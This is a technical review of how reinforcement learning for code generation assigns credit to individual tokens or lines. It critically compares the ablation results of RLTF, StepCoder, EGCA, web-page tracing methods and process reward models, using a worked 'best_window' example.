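Liu and colleagues tested RLTF on CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, using the 5,000 training problems and 5,000 test problems of APPS. Half of the training steps taught the model to imitate reference solutions. The other half used reinforcement learning on a rolling store of 6,400 programs that the model had written recently. Adding the rewards one at a time gave these results, in per cent:

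| Training | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions only | 1.30 | 3.39 | 4.68 | 10.51 | 17.80 |
| + whole-program reward | 1.37 | 3.50 | 4.92 | 10.63 | 18.31 |
| + line penalty | 1.41 | 3.67 | 5.10 | 11.08 | 19.32 |
| + share of tests passed | 1.45 | 3.78 | 5.21 | 11.23 | 19.92 |

Every addition helped on every measure. The line penalty contributed the most in only three of the five columns, although Liu and colleagues say that it contributed the most. It added 0.17 points at pass@5, 0.45 at pass@100 and 1.01 at pass@1000, each time more than either of the other rewards. But the whole-program reward added more at pass@1 (0.07 points against 0.04) and at pass@10 (0.24 against 0.18).

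On 5,000 problems, the penalty's gain of 0.04 points with a single attempt amounts to two more solved problems, while its gain of 1.01 points with a thousand attempts amounts to about 50. The gain may be larger with more attempts because making one way of writing a line less likely leaves more probability for all the others, which makes the samples more varied. Liu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

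The gain from each reward also depends on the order in which the table's rows add them, because the rewards overlap. Training with the line penalty and the reward for the share of tests passed, but without the whole-program reward, gave a pass@1 of 1.38, compared with 1.37 for the whole-program reward alone.

It is also hard to credit the gain to the location of the penalty, because the extra term raises the total penalty on the crashing version from 54 to 81. The third row therefore differs from the second in both the size of the penalty and where it falls. A run that spread the same total evenly, giving every token −0.9, would have shown whether it matters that the penalty lands on the reported line, but the comparison does not include one.

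Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the line penalty:

| Line penalty | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| pass@5 | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.67 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.57 |
| pass@10 | 4.72 | 4.99 | 5.10 | 5.04 | 5.06 | 5.00 |

Every penalty tested did better than none, but there is no clear trend among them. The best value is −0.3 at pass@1, −0.4 at pass@5 and −0.2 at pass@10, so the chosen −0.3 is no better supported than its neighbours.

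The first column is a reason for caution. Training with a line penalty of zero should do at least as well as the whole-program reward alone, which scored 1.37 at pass@1 in the earlier table. Here it scores 1.31, and that gap of 0.06 points is larger than the 0.04 attributed to the line penalty. Other settings also had larger effects than the line penalty. Raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.6 to 1.0, which makes the model's programs more varied, lifted pass@1 from 1.37 to 1.45.

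Together, the two finer rewards raised pass@1 by 0.08 points when the model trained on its own recent programs and by 0.05 when it trained on a fixed collection. The larger gain with recent programs makes sense for a penalty that targets mistakes, since a fixed collection contains errors that the model may no longer make. On CodeGen, a larger model with 2.7 billion parameters, the complete method raised pass@1 from 1.64 to 2.04, but Liu and colleagues did not measure the line penalty's effect separately on that model.

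To see which failures changed, the researchers sampled an average of 20 programs from CodeGen for each test problem, before and after training. The share of programs with syntax or runtime errors fell, with syntax errors falling most, and the share that passed rose. The share of wrong answers also rose, because many programs that would previously have crashed now ran to the end and returned the wrong result. Timeouts increased slightly for a similar reason.

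A line penalty should produce that pattern, since it applies to crashes and does not apply to wrong answers. But the pattern is weak evidence for the line penalty in particular, because the whole-program reward ranks a crash below a wrong answer and would push the model in the same direction by itself.

### Other systems that use error locations

A few months before RLTF, *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) used the compiler's error location differently, cutting the program off at the first token the compiler flagged and giving the shortened program a reward of −1. If `best_window` lacked its colon, this would remove lines 7 to 9 from the update, so the model would not be penalised for code after the mistake. The correct lines before the mistake would still share the penalty.

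*FALCON* (Li, He et al., 2024) is the clearest successor to RLTF. It keeps RLTF's method of applying a reward to a chosen span of tokens, and its formula for the share of tests passed. It also stores past errors by type, together with the lines where they occurred, and penalises common types more heavily. If index errors made up 40% of the stored errors, a new one would receive a penalty of 0.4, while an error from a type that made up 5% would receive 0.05. The size of this penalty depends on how often the model has made that type of error, and does not require the line number to be right.

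On APPS, *FALCON* reports a pass@1 of 3.50% with CodeT5, against 3.27% for RLTF. (The RLTF figure is higher than the 1.45% above because it includes a step that repairs failed programs.) But *FALCON* also rewards coding style and low complexity and retrieves solutions to similar past problems. Its experiments switch whole memories on and off, so they do not show what the error lines contributed. In *FALCON*'s rerun of RLTF on a newer model, RLTF did no better than PPOCoder, which uses no line numbers.

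*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) still groups RLTF with the methods that learn from final results, and lists sparse rewards and unstable training as problems they share. The grouping is fair, since RLTF can penalise a line only after the program is finished and Python has tried to run it.

Like RLTF, *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026) sorts failures before deciding which tokens to blame. But it looks for the location of a fault only when a program runs and fails its tests, the case RLTF cannot handle. There is no error message in that case, so the method compares the program's execution with that of a reference solution and looks for the first point where they differ.

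## Using execution traces to choose which tokens to blame

An *execution trace* records which lines a program ran, in what order, and what values its variables held. A program that runs to the end and returns a wrong answer produces a trace but no error message, so a trace can help with the silent version of `best_window`, where the line penalty has no effect. The simplest use of a trace is to rule out lines that never ran. With more work, it can also show where the program first went wrong.

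### Leaving out code that never ran

StepCoder (Dou et al.) trains with PPO and masks the tokens that did not run during the tests. Code that never ran cannot have changed the result, so it should get neither credit nor blame.

Human debuggers use the same rule. *Can defects be fixed with weak test suites?* (2017), an analysis of 50 real Java bugs, lists it first among seven strategies for finding a fault. In one case the rule left many candidates, and the analysts found the faulty method only after also ruling out library calls and simple wrappers.

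On `best_window`, the effect of the mask depends on the test:

| Version | Test | Lines that never run | Tokens left in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent bug | `[1, 5]`, `k = 1` | 7 and 8 | 70 |
| Silent bug | `[1, 2, 3, 9]`, `k = 2` | None | 90 |
| Crashing bug | `[1, 2, 3, 9]`, `k = 2` | 9 | 80 |

With `[1, 5]`, the silent version sets `last` to 0, skips the loop body and returns 1 instead of 5. The mask exempts the 20 tokens of lines 7 and 8 from blame, and those lines are correct. With the longer list, the loop runs once, so every line runs and the mask exempts nothing. The same happens if the tests include both lists and a line counts as run whenever any test reaches it. The mask therefore exempts fewer tokens when the tests cover more lines.

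Since blame on irrelevant tokens averages out, the mask mainly reduces noise. By the earlier rule of thumb, the number of samples needed grows with the number of irrelevant choices, so masking 20 of 90 equally uncertain tokens saves a little over a fifth of the samples. In an APPS example from Dou and colleagues, one test runs 75% of a correct solution, so masking the rest would save about a quarter.

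The mask can also introduce a small bias. When line 8 is indented inside a loop that never runs, it receives no penalty for a wrong answer. If the model did not indent the line, it would run after the loop and share the penalty.

Taken literally, the rule also exempts every token of a program that does not compile, because none of it runs. Yet Dou and colleagues found that their method made compile errors less likely. Either their software makes an exception for such programs, or the positive updates from working programs were enough to reduce these errors.

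StepCoder's second component is a curriculum. At first the model receives most of a correct solution and writes only the end. Once it succeeds often enough, the starting point moves towards the beginning, until the model writes the whole program. For `best_window`, an early stage might supply lines 1 to 5 and leave the model to write the loop. The starting points sit at conditional statements. A solution with $E$ conditional statements gets $\lceil\sqrt{E}\,\rceil$ stages, so one with nine gets three.

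Dou and colleagues tested the two components separately on a model with 6.7 billion parameters. These are the pass@1 results on APPS+, in per cent:

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 53.7 | 20.1 | 5.0 | 31.7 |
| PPO + mask | 58.7 | 21.7 | 7.1 | 34.6 |
| PPO + curriculum | 58.4 | 23.3 | 8.6 | 35.5 |
| PPO + both | 59.7 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 36.1 |

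Adding the mask to plain PPO helps the model solve about 53 more of the roughly 1,840 test problems. This is a larger gain than that of RLTF, which scored 32.7% in the same comparison. When the curriculum is already in use, adding the mask helps the model solve only about 11 more, which may be within the noise of a single training run. On the 140 competition problems, the model trained with the curriculum solves 12 with or without the mask.

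The curriculum and the mask may overlap because they remove some of the same noise. The update leaves out the part of the solution that the curriculum supplies, so early in training the mask has less irrelevant code to remove.

### Comparing the run with a correct one

The mask cannot distinguish between lines that all ran. EGCA, the method that *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* introduced in March 2026, is meant for that case. It runs the faulty program alongside a reference solution and blames the first place where they differ:

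1. A language model acting as a debugger reads the problem and the reference solution and lists constraints, such as the kind of loop or the data structures to use. The training system adds these to the prompt.
2. The policy writes 16 programs. Each gets a reward equal to the share of tests it passes, or zero if it breaks a constraint. Its advantage is this reward minus the group's mean.
3. Software sorts the programs into four classes.
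4. If a program runs but fails a test, the software runs it and the reference on the first failing input and records the variables after each block of code. An average program has about 12 blocks. The debugger model compares the two records and picks the first block where they differ.

The software checks the classes in this order:

| Class | Condition | Share of programs | Tokens that receive the advantage |
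|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Compile or runtime error | 8% | The reported location |
| Constraint | Breaks a constraint, or its structure is too different from the reference | 12% | All |
| Correct | Passes every test and meets the constraints | 45% | All |
| Logic | Any other program | 35% | The first block that differs |

Write $A$ for the program's advantage, $T$ for its number of tokens and $S$ for the set of tokens to blame in a syntax or logic failure. The advantage of token $t$ is

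$$a_t = \begin{cases} A/T & \text{correct or constraint} \\ A/|S| & \text{syntax or logic, } t \text{ in } S \\ 0 & \text{syntax or logic, } t \text{ not in } S. \end{cases}$$

The token advantages always add up to $A$, so EGCA redistributes the penalty among tokens without changing its total. RLTF instead adds a second penalty to the first.

For the silent version, the comparison on `[1, 2, 3, 9]` with `k = 2` looks like this:

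| Point in the program | Correct version | Silent version |
|---|---|---|
| After line 4 | `total` and `best` are 3 | The same |
| After line 5 | `last` is 2 | `last` is 1 |
| After the first pass | `total` and `best` are 5 | The same |
| After the second pass | `total` and `best` are 12 | There is no second pass |
| Line 9 | Returns 12 | Returns 5 |

The first difference is on line 5, where the bug is. Suppose this list is the only test, and the group again contains one correct program, one that crashes and two with the silent bug. The silent version has an advantage of −0.25. A uniform update spreads that over 90 tokens, or about −0.003 each. EGCA puts the same −0.25 on the ten tokens of line 5, or −0.025 each, and leaves the other 80 alone. (Earlier examples gave every token the full −0.25. Dividing by the length changes the scale but not the proportions.)

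The EGCA paper gives the example of a program that finds the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. The program compares two numbers with `>=` where it should use `>`, so it returns 4 instead of 3 for `[1, 3, 3, 5]`. The runs agree for two comparisons and diverge at the third, when the program compares one 3 with the other. EGCA then applies the whole penalty to the code around that operator.

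### Where the first difference misleads

EGCA handles the crashing version badly. An `IndexError` is a runtime error, so EGCA assigns the program to the syntax class and puts the whole penalty on line 7. RLTF makes the same mistake, but its whole-program reward still gives line 5 a small penalty, while EGCA gives it none. An appendix to the EGCA paper defines the syntax class more narrowly, as programs that fail to parse or compile. If crashes counted as logic failures instead, the comparison would correctly stop at line 5.

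A correct line can also be the first to differ from the reference. Suppose a program numbers its windows by their last element rather than their first. A correct version sets `last = n` on line 5, loops over `range(k, last)` on line 6, and adjusts line 7 to match. If line 6 instead reads `range(k, last - 1)`, the bug is on that line. But on the usual list, `last` is 4 in this program and 2 in the reference, so a strict comparison blames line 5. The structural check is unlikely to help because the two programs have the same structure. EGCA relies on the debugger model to recognise that the variables mean different things, and the paper acknowledges that aligning the programs mechanically is not reliable enough.

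Training can also discourage correct programs that have a different structure. For example, a program could solve the `best_window` task by storing running totals for the whole list and subtracting pairs of them. If the constraints called for a sliding window, that program would get a reward of zero even though it passes every test, and training would make it less probable. The paper describes such cases as rare and suggests exempting programs that pass all tests, but the published method does not include this exemption.

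The formula also concentrates the update on the faulty line when a faulty program scores above its group's average. In a group of two crashing programs and two silent ones, tested on both `[1, 2, 3, 9]` and `[9, 1, 2, 3]`, the silent programs each pass one test and the crashing programs pass neither, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Each silent program has an advantage of +0.25, and EGCA places all of it on line 5. That line's tokens, including the `- 1` that makes it wrong, are reinforced nine times as strongly as they would be under a uniform update.

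Concentrating the penalty also removes a useful cancellation. In the group with one correct program and three faulty ones, the uniform updates to lines 1 to 4 added up to zero. Under EGCA, those lines still share the correct program's reward but none of the penalties. The effect on an arbitrary choice, such as the name `total`, still averages out over many groups but no longer within one, so some of the noise that EGCA removes comes back. The paper reports that training with localised credit was stable only at a smaller learning rate, half the rate used in two related papers.

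### How much the location matters

The EGCA paper trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on APPS+ and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP. To check whether the location matters, it also placed the penalty at the last difference, which for the silent version would be line 9, and at a random block that ran. The pass@1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 65.4 |
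| GRPO | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| EGCA, first difference | 82.1 | 68.9 |
| EGCA, last difference | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| EGCA, random place | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| EGCA, no localisation | 79.0 | 67.4 |

EGCA beats GRPO by 3.1 points on HumanEval, or about five of its 164 problems, and by 1.5 points on MBPP. The most useful control concentrates the penalty just as tightly but in a random place, and it scores about the same as GRPO. This suggests that the gain comes from finding the right block rather than from concentrating the penalty alone.

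The last row is harder to interpret because it matches plain GRPO to the decimal on both benchmarks. Besides localisation, EGCA adds constraints to the prompts, ties the reward to them and checks each program's structure, and the baselines had none of these additions. If the last row repeats the GRPO result, no run combined the constraints with a uniform update, so the gain of 3.1 points mixes the effects of the constraints and localisation. If it is a separate run, the constraints had no measurable effect.

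If both used the constraints, the difference between the first-difference and random-place runs avoids this problem and is a better estimate of what localisation contributes than the comparison with GRPO. The difference is 2.5 points on HumanEval, or about four problems, and 1.8 points on MBPP.

The comparison with StepCoder is also uncertain. The paper gives 78.7% and 67.0% for a baseline it labels StepCoder's mask. Dou and colleagues published the same figures for their complete system, including the curriculum, so the row may not measure the mask alone. The strongest baseline is CodeRL+, which adds a training objective about what code does when it runs but does not locate faults. It scored 81.6% on HumanEval, less than one problem behind EGCA, and 67.4% on MBPP.

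#### The role of the debugger model

The debugger model sees a correct solution and tells the policy where it went wrong, so the policy might be learning from a stronger model rather than from better-placed credit. The EGCA paper tried three debuggers:

| Debugger | Debugger's own score (HumanEval / MBPP) | Policy after EGCA (HumanEval / MBPP) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7 / 69.2 | 78.9 / 66.1 |
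| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 84.8 / 79.2 | 82.1 / 68.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Not given | 83.7 / 67.8 |

The policy was 7.9 points ahead of the smallest debugger on HumanEval before training and 8.2 points ahead afterwards, so the final lead, which the paper emphasises, is weak evidence for its conclusion that the policy is not copying its debugger's skill. With that debugger, EGCA does slightly worse than plain GRPO on HumanEval and 1.3 points worse on MBPP.

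Only the larger debuggers produce a gain over GRPO, and the 7-billion-parameter one is better at coding than the policy on both benchmarks. The policy may therefore be copying the debugger, but a better coder is probably also better at reading traces, which could explain the gain instead. Either way, comparing traces is not enough without a capable model to interpret them. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the debugger, the HumanEval score rose by a further 1.6 points and the MBPP score fell by 1.1.

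Two more controls use the teacher model directly. Training the policy to imitate the teacher's programs gave 60.9% on HumanEval and 58.1% on MBPP, well below the untrained model. Using the teacher's judgement as a reward gave 76.3% and 66.1%. Neither method reproduced the gain, but the imitation result is weak evidence because imitation can lower a model's scores whoever wrote the programs. When Dou and colleagues trained the same base model to imitate the solutions in APPS+, its HumanEval score fell from 78.0% to 55.5%.

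EGCA took 18% longer to train than GRPO. It compares traces only for logic failures, about a third of the programs, so the extra time depends on how often the model writes code that runs but gives a wrong answer. Needing a reference solution restricts EGCA more, because many practical programming tasks don't come with one, though competition problems usually do.

### Tracing the behaviour of web pages

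Interactive web pages rarely have a reference solution to run for comparison, since two good versions of the same game may share almost no code. But a page has many separate behaviours, and some can work while others fail. Two papers from 2026 use these partial failures to choose which tokens to blame.

In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from the actions that succeed on a generated page. During training, an AI agent opens each page in a browser and tries up to eight actions, such as clicking a button or pressing a key, and a judge model decides which ones succeeded. For each successful action, the browser's debugging tools list the function that was running and the chain of functions that called it. Software then maps these functions back to the tokens that the policy wrote.

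They call this *Action-Trace Credit*. A token in the innermost function has depth 0, one in its caller has depth 1, and each further step adds one. Before rescaling, the token's weight is

$$w = 1 + 0.5 \times \text{sgn}(A) \times 0.9^{\,d},$$

where $d$ is the depth and $\text{sgn}(A)$ is +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the page's advantage. Code outside the traces has a weight of 1. On a good page, the innermost code behind a working action has a weight of 1.5, so training reinforces it more. On a bad page its weight is 0.5, which protects it from half the penalty. The weights are then rescaled so that the average token still receives the page's advantage.

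On a page where the start button works but the jump key does not, Action-Trace Credit would protect the code behind the start button even if the page as a whole were poor. The rest of the page, including the code for the jump and for anything the agent never tried, would take more of the blame. The traces cover only about 23% of the code, so the method falls far short of identifying a faulty line.

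Wang and colleagues added the method last, after the judge and the reference screenshots. The score on 156 mini-games rose from 70.3 to 75.3, while accuracy on ordinary web pages barely changed, from 56.8% to 56.9%. The clearer benefit was that training reached a comparable reward in about 1.84 times fewer steps.

The scores for the games' appearance and function rose by similar amounts, 5.2 and 5.0 points. This is surprising for a method that favours the code behind successful actions. It may be because that code often also draws the picture in browser games, or because of variation between training runs.

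*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model instead of a recorded trace. The judge reads the page's code, works out how the page would behave, lists the requirements it fails to meet and quotes the code responsible. Software then finds the quoted tokens and expands the selection to include the surrounding function, the functions that call it or that it calls, and code that uses the same variables.

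The worked example is a poker quiz that shows the player's accuracy. The program counts an answer only if it is correct, so the accuracy reads 100% after the first correct answer, however many wrong ones came before. The judge quotes the lines that update the count. The expansion adds the rest of that function, the function that displays the percentage, and the code that responds to the submit button.

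On a page with a negative advantage, quoted tokens have a weight of 3, related tokens 1.5 and all others 1. Because `best_window` is a single function, all its other lines would count as related if the judge quoted line 5 of the silent version. With an advantage of −0.25, each token of line 5 would get −0.75 and every other token −0.375. The faulty line would receive 20% of the total penalty, compared with 11% under a uniform update and 100% under EGCA. On a long page with many functions, a smaller share of the tokens would count as related.

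On a page with a positive advantage, the weights change. Diagnosed code keeps a weight of 1 and the rest gets 1.2, so training reinforces the suspect code less than its surroundings. This avoids the problem that EGCA has with a faulty program that beats its group. Jin and colleagues also tried penalising diagnosed code on every page, including the good ones. The pass rates on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of small web applications, were:

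| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation of example pages only | 26.85% |
| + binary reward | 27.00% |
| + graded reward | 33.00% |
| + graded reward, diagnosed code always penalised | 37.00% |
| + graded reward, weights that depend on the advantage | 41.25% |

Adding the diagnoses to the graded reward improved results by 8.25 points, more than the 6 points gained by switching from the binary reward to the graded one. Each figure is an average over eight evaluation runs, which reduces the noise from testing but not the noise from training.

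The weights also make the updates larger, so the location of the penalty may not explain the whole gain. In the `best_window` example, the total penalty grows from 22.5 to 37.5. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their weights change the total penalty as well as its distribution, but they did not test the same weights on randomly chosen code, a check that the EGCA paper included. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, may also pass on some of its knowledge of web programming through the code it selects.

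### When the mistake is missing code

All these methods assign blame to code the program contains. When a program fails because code is missing (an *error of omission*), the missing code has no tokens to penalise.

Suppose the model leaves out line 8 of `best_window`, which updates `best`. The other eight lines are correct, but the function always returns the sum of the first window. For `[1, 2, 3, 9]` with `k = 2`, it returns 3 instead of 12. Python reports no error and every line runs, so neither a line penalty nor StepCoder's mask can help. EGCA would find that `best` stays at 3 after the first pass while the reference has 5. It would then have to blame a neighbouring block, most likely the one containing line 7, even though line 7 is correct.

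Such errors are common in human code. The survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) reports that about 30% of the real faults in Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs, involve omitted code, and that such faults are generally hard to locate. Language models make these errors too. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) sorted the errors of six models by cause into 13 types, including missing conditions and missing steps.

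*SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a frequent example from APPS+, a program that reads a number, doubles it and never prints the result. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, examined 86,726 programs with compile or runtime errors, written by seven models in four languages. They found that generated code often lacks basic checks on input or memory use.

Fault localisation researchers still have no agreed way to mark where code is missing. Rezaalipour and Furia mark the places just before and after the gap, taking into account whether the missing line belongs inside a loop or function. For the missing line 8, their method would mark line 7 and the `return` statement.

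Marking the code after the gap makes some sense for a language model, which writes one token at a time. After line 7, the model began the `return` statement when it should have written another line of the loop. Penalising the first token of that statement makes it less probable at that point and leaves more probability for the missing line. If the missing code belongs at the end, as with the forgotten print statement, the token to penalise is the one that ends the program. Penalising line 7 or the rest of the `return` statement serves no purpose.

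Many omissions, however, have no single position in the code. If `k` is larger than the list, `best_window` returns the sum of the whole list without raising an error. None of the existing lines is wrong, and the missing check on `k` could go before line 2, before line 3 or in several other places.

The two web-page methods avoid guessing which tokens to blame for missing code. Wang and colleagues chose to trace successful actions partly because missing logic can't appear in the trace of a failed one. Jin and colleagues tell their judge not to treat a place where code might be added as faulty. A missing feature still lowers the page's reward, and if the software can't link any of the judge's findings to code, every token gets the same weight.

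A whole-program reward can be used without locating the fault. If a group contains one correct program and three that lack only line 8, comparing them penalises the early `return`, the token where they first differ, which is the right update for an omission. The same kind of comparison penalised the wrong tokens on line 5.

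## Scoring each line with a trained reward model

Missing code has no tokens to penalise, but a model can be trained to predict whether an unfinished program could be completed correctly. This *process reward model* takes the problem and the code written so far as input, and outputs a score at the end of each line. Once trained, it needs no error message or reference solution.

Training the reward model takes many labelled lines of code. Having programmers label them by hand would cost too much, so researchers produce the labels by running code.

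### Labelling a line by finishing the program

In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) label each *prefix*, the program up to the end of a given line. The policy writes up to 20 completions of the prefix. If any of them passes all the tests, the prefix counts as correct and its last line gets +1. If all 20 fail, the line gets −1.

Binary search avoids most of the completions needed to test every prefix. If a long prefix can be completed into a correct program, so can every shorter one, because the completion can include the missing lines. There should therefore be a single point where the program goes from correct to wrong, and each test halves the range of lines where that point could be. A program of 17 lines, about the average in Dai and colleagues' data, needs at most 100 completions instead of 340.

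In a nine-line program, the search first tests the prefix through line 5. In the silent version of `best_window`, line 5 contains the bug, `last = n - k - 1`, but a completion can make up for it by writing `for i in range(last + 1)` on line 6. If one of the 20 completions does so, lines 1 to 5 all get +1. The search then tests the prefix through line 7, which includes the uncorrected `range(last)`. If no completion passes from that prefix or from the prefix through line 6, lines 6 to 9 get −1. The first line labelled wrong is then line 6, which is identical in the correct program.

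The label on line 6 does make some sense, because that line was a chance to correct the count. But its position depends on the policy as well as on the program:

| Latest repair that the policy can write | Prefixes tested | First line labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None after line 5 | 5, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| `range(last + 1)` on line 6 | 5, 7, 6 | 6 |
| A fresh calculation on line 9 | 5, 7, 8, 9 | 9 |

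The fresh calculation could be `return max(sum(nums[i:i + k]) for i in range(n - k + 1))`, which doesn't use the loop's results, so the program can still be made correct after line 8. The label marks the point from which this particular policy no longer recovers. In this example, it falls on the buggy line only for the weakest policy.

The label also depends on chance. If 5% of completions contain the repair, a set of 20 includes at least one of them 64% of the time, so the same line could get either label. The label can also miss a large drop in the chance of success. A line that cuts it from 90% to 20% still gets +1 about 99% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a prefix as its probability of leading to a correct answer. This measure would show the drop, but it too has to be estimated from a limited number of completions.

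The method works well for missing code. If the model leaves out line 8 of `best_window`, the prefix through line 7 is still easy to complete, so the only line labelled wrong is the early `return`, where the model should have written something else.

### Labelling a line by changing a correct program

PRLCoder, the method in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, starts from a reference solution. A teacher model rewrites one line at a time, either to change what the line does or to do the same thing in a different way. Software then tests the solution with the new line in place. If every test passes, the prefix ending in that line becomes a positive example; otherwise, it becomes a negative one. Prefixes of the unchanged solution are also positive examples.

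Suppose the teacher changes line 5 of the correct `best_window` to `last = n - k - 1`. Lines 6 to 9 stay the same, so they don't compensate for the mistake. The program fails, and line 5 is labelled faulty after one run of the tests instead of dozens of completions. This works only if a test catches the change. For some MBPP problems, programs with faulty lines passed all three tests, so the first version of the paper used a teacher model to write more tests.

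Keeping the rest of the solution fixed can also turn a harmless change into a failure. If the teacher renames the variable and writes `steps = n - k`, line 6 still refers to `last`, so the program crashes and a good line counts as wrong. The mistakes also come from the teacher rather than the policy, although the paper reports that the two kinds of mistake overlap considerably.

The paper used these labels in two ways. One was to train a reward model and use its scores in PPO. The other was *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no reward model. It takes pairs of good and bad continuations and makes the good one more probable relative to the bad one. The overall results on APPS+ were:

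| Training | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| StepCoder | 36.1% |
| PRLCoder, PPO with scores for each line | 35.2% |
| PRLCoder, DPO on single lines | 36.7% |
| PRLCoder, DPO on blocks of code | 38.8% |

Scoring lines with the reward model worked slightly worse than StepCoder, which trains no reward model. The same labels were more useful without the reward model, and the paper suggests this may be because the model was about 75% accurate.

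A reward model with 75% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the lines it flags, because most lines in a faulty program are correct. The reward model in the first version labelled 84% of correct lines and 65% of wrong ones accurately. In a program with eight correct lines and one wrong one, it would flag 1.3 correct lines on average and catch the wrong one about two times in three, so roughly two thirds of the lines it flagged would be correct.

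### Scoring the plan instead of the code

*CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores the steps of the plan that a model writes in words before it writes code. Each step's label is the average share of tests passed by the programs generated from it. A reward model trained in the usual way, without test results as input, was no better than chance at choosing between candidate solutions. It became useful once its input also included the finished code and the results of running it. When it chose among 16 attempts by GPT-4o-mini at each of 100 introductory APPS problems, its choices solved 54, compared with 38 for the best of three existing process reward models.

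Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, object that CodePRM is not a process reward model in the usual sense, because it cannot score an unfinished program. This limitation matters less in training, where every rollout is complete before the update, than when a system has to choose the next step while it is still writing. But Li and colleagues used CodePRM only to choose and repair solutions, and left training for future work.

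### A reward at each line and a start for the critic

Dai and colleagues used their reward model in two ways while training with PPO. The first was to add a small reward at the end of each line. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the total reward for a program of $T$ lines is

$$R = R_{\text{tests}} + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{m=1}^{T} s_m,$$

where $R_{\text{tests}}$ is 1 if the program passes all tests and 0 otherwise, and $s_m$ is the score of line $m$, between about −1 and +1. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.25 for a failed program and 0.025 for one that passes. Failed programs get the larger weight because the test result tells the policy so little about them. For a program that already works, extra reward mostly gives the policy something to exploit. With these weights, a failed program can get at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975, so failing never pays better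 than passing.

Suppose the reward model reproduces the search labels for the silent version. Lines 1 to 5 then each receive a reward of 0.25/9, or about 0.028, and lines 6 to 9 each receive a penalty of the same size. Since later rewards count towards earlier tokens, the tokens of line 6 get −0.111 and those of line 5 get −0.083 before any baseline is subtracted. The faulty line 5 therefore gets the same penalty as the correct line 7, despite its positive label.

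In the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models in the study, a single token often combines a line break with the characters before it, such as a closing bracket and a colon. Dai and colleagues gave rewards only at the 50 most common tokens that contain a line break, so a line with an unusual ending gets no reward.

The reward model's second use is to initialise PPO's critic, which predicts something close to what the labels record. The critic then starts with some idea of which prefixes can still succeed, rather than learning this from test results alone, and keeps learning during training.

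### What the scores added

These are the pass@1 results on the 612 problems of LiveCodeBench for Qwen2.5-7B and Doubao-Lite, a ByteDance model of similar size:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.9% | 23.5% |
| PPO with a pass-or-fail reward | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| + rewards for each line | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| + critic start | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| + both | 30.1% | 29.8% |

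Combining the line rewards with the critic start gives the best result for both models, with gains of 2.6 and 1.6 points, or about 16 and 10 problems. Their separate effects are less consistent. The critic start contributes more than the line rewards for Qwen, but nothing alone for Doubao-Lite. On HumanEval, Doubao-Lite rose from 65.1% to 70.9% with both, but Qwen scored 76.0% with line rewards alone and only 74.3% with both. Dai and colleagues averaged over ten samples per problem, but that does not remove the noise from training.

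The critic's gain may also have another source. Dai and colleagues built the reward model by taking the critic from an earlier PPO run and training it further on the line labels. The new critic therefore started with the training from that whole run as well as from the labels. A run that started from the old critic, without the labels, would have separated the two effects.

Training with the reward model consistently helped for answers longer than about 100 tokens, but made no difference or was slightly harmful for shorter ones. This pattern fits the earlier argument that a shared reward gets noisier as the number of irrelevant choices grows. At 90 tokens, `best_window` would fall just below that length.

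Surprisingly, scoring each line made little difference on hard problems, where the model rarely succeeds and finer feedback should be most valuable. The score on these went from 1.4% to 1.7% for Qwen and from 1.7% to 1.6% for Doubao-Lite. The largest gains were on easy problems for Qwen, from 60.9% to 66.3%, and on medium ones for Doubao-Lite, from 7.2% to 12.0%. This may be because the line labels, like the whole-program reward, depend on the policy sometimes succeeding. A prefix gets +1 only if the policy can complete it, so on a problem that the policy almost never solves, nearly every line gets −1, including the first.

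### Which labels to train on

Labels of this kind can do harm. Dai and colleagues trained the reward model on four selections of Doubao-Lite's programs and used each version in PPO:

| Programs used to train the reward model | Lines labelled −1 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44% | 26.9% |
| All except those for problems where no program could be saved | 24% | 27.8% |
| Only those for problems with mixed results | 28% | 26.9% |
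| Only failed programs with a correctable prefix | 13% | 29.8% |

PPO without any reward model scored 28.2%, so three of the four selections made the policy worse. If every line of every program for a problem has the same label, the reward model can learn to recognise the problem instead of the faulty line. A failed program with a correctable prefix contains both labels and the point where one changes to the other.

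Whether the method helped at all depended on the choice of data. Dai and colleagues compared the four selections on LiveCodeBench, the same benchmark as the main result, so the 29.8% partly reflects picking the best of four. The Qwen result is better evidence because they had tested the selections on the other model.

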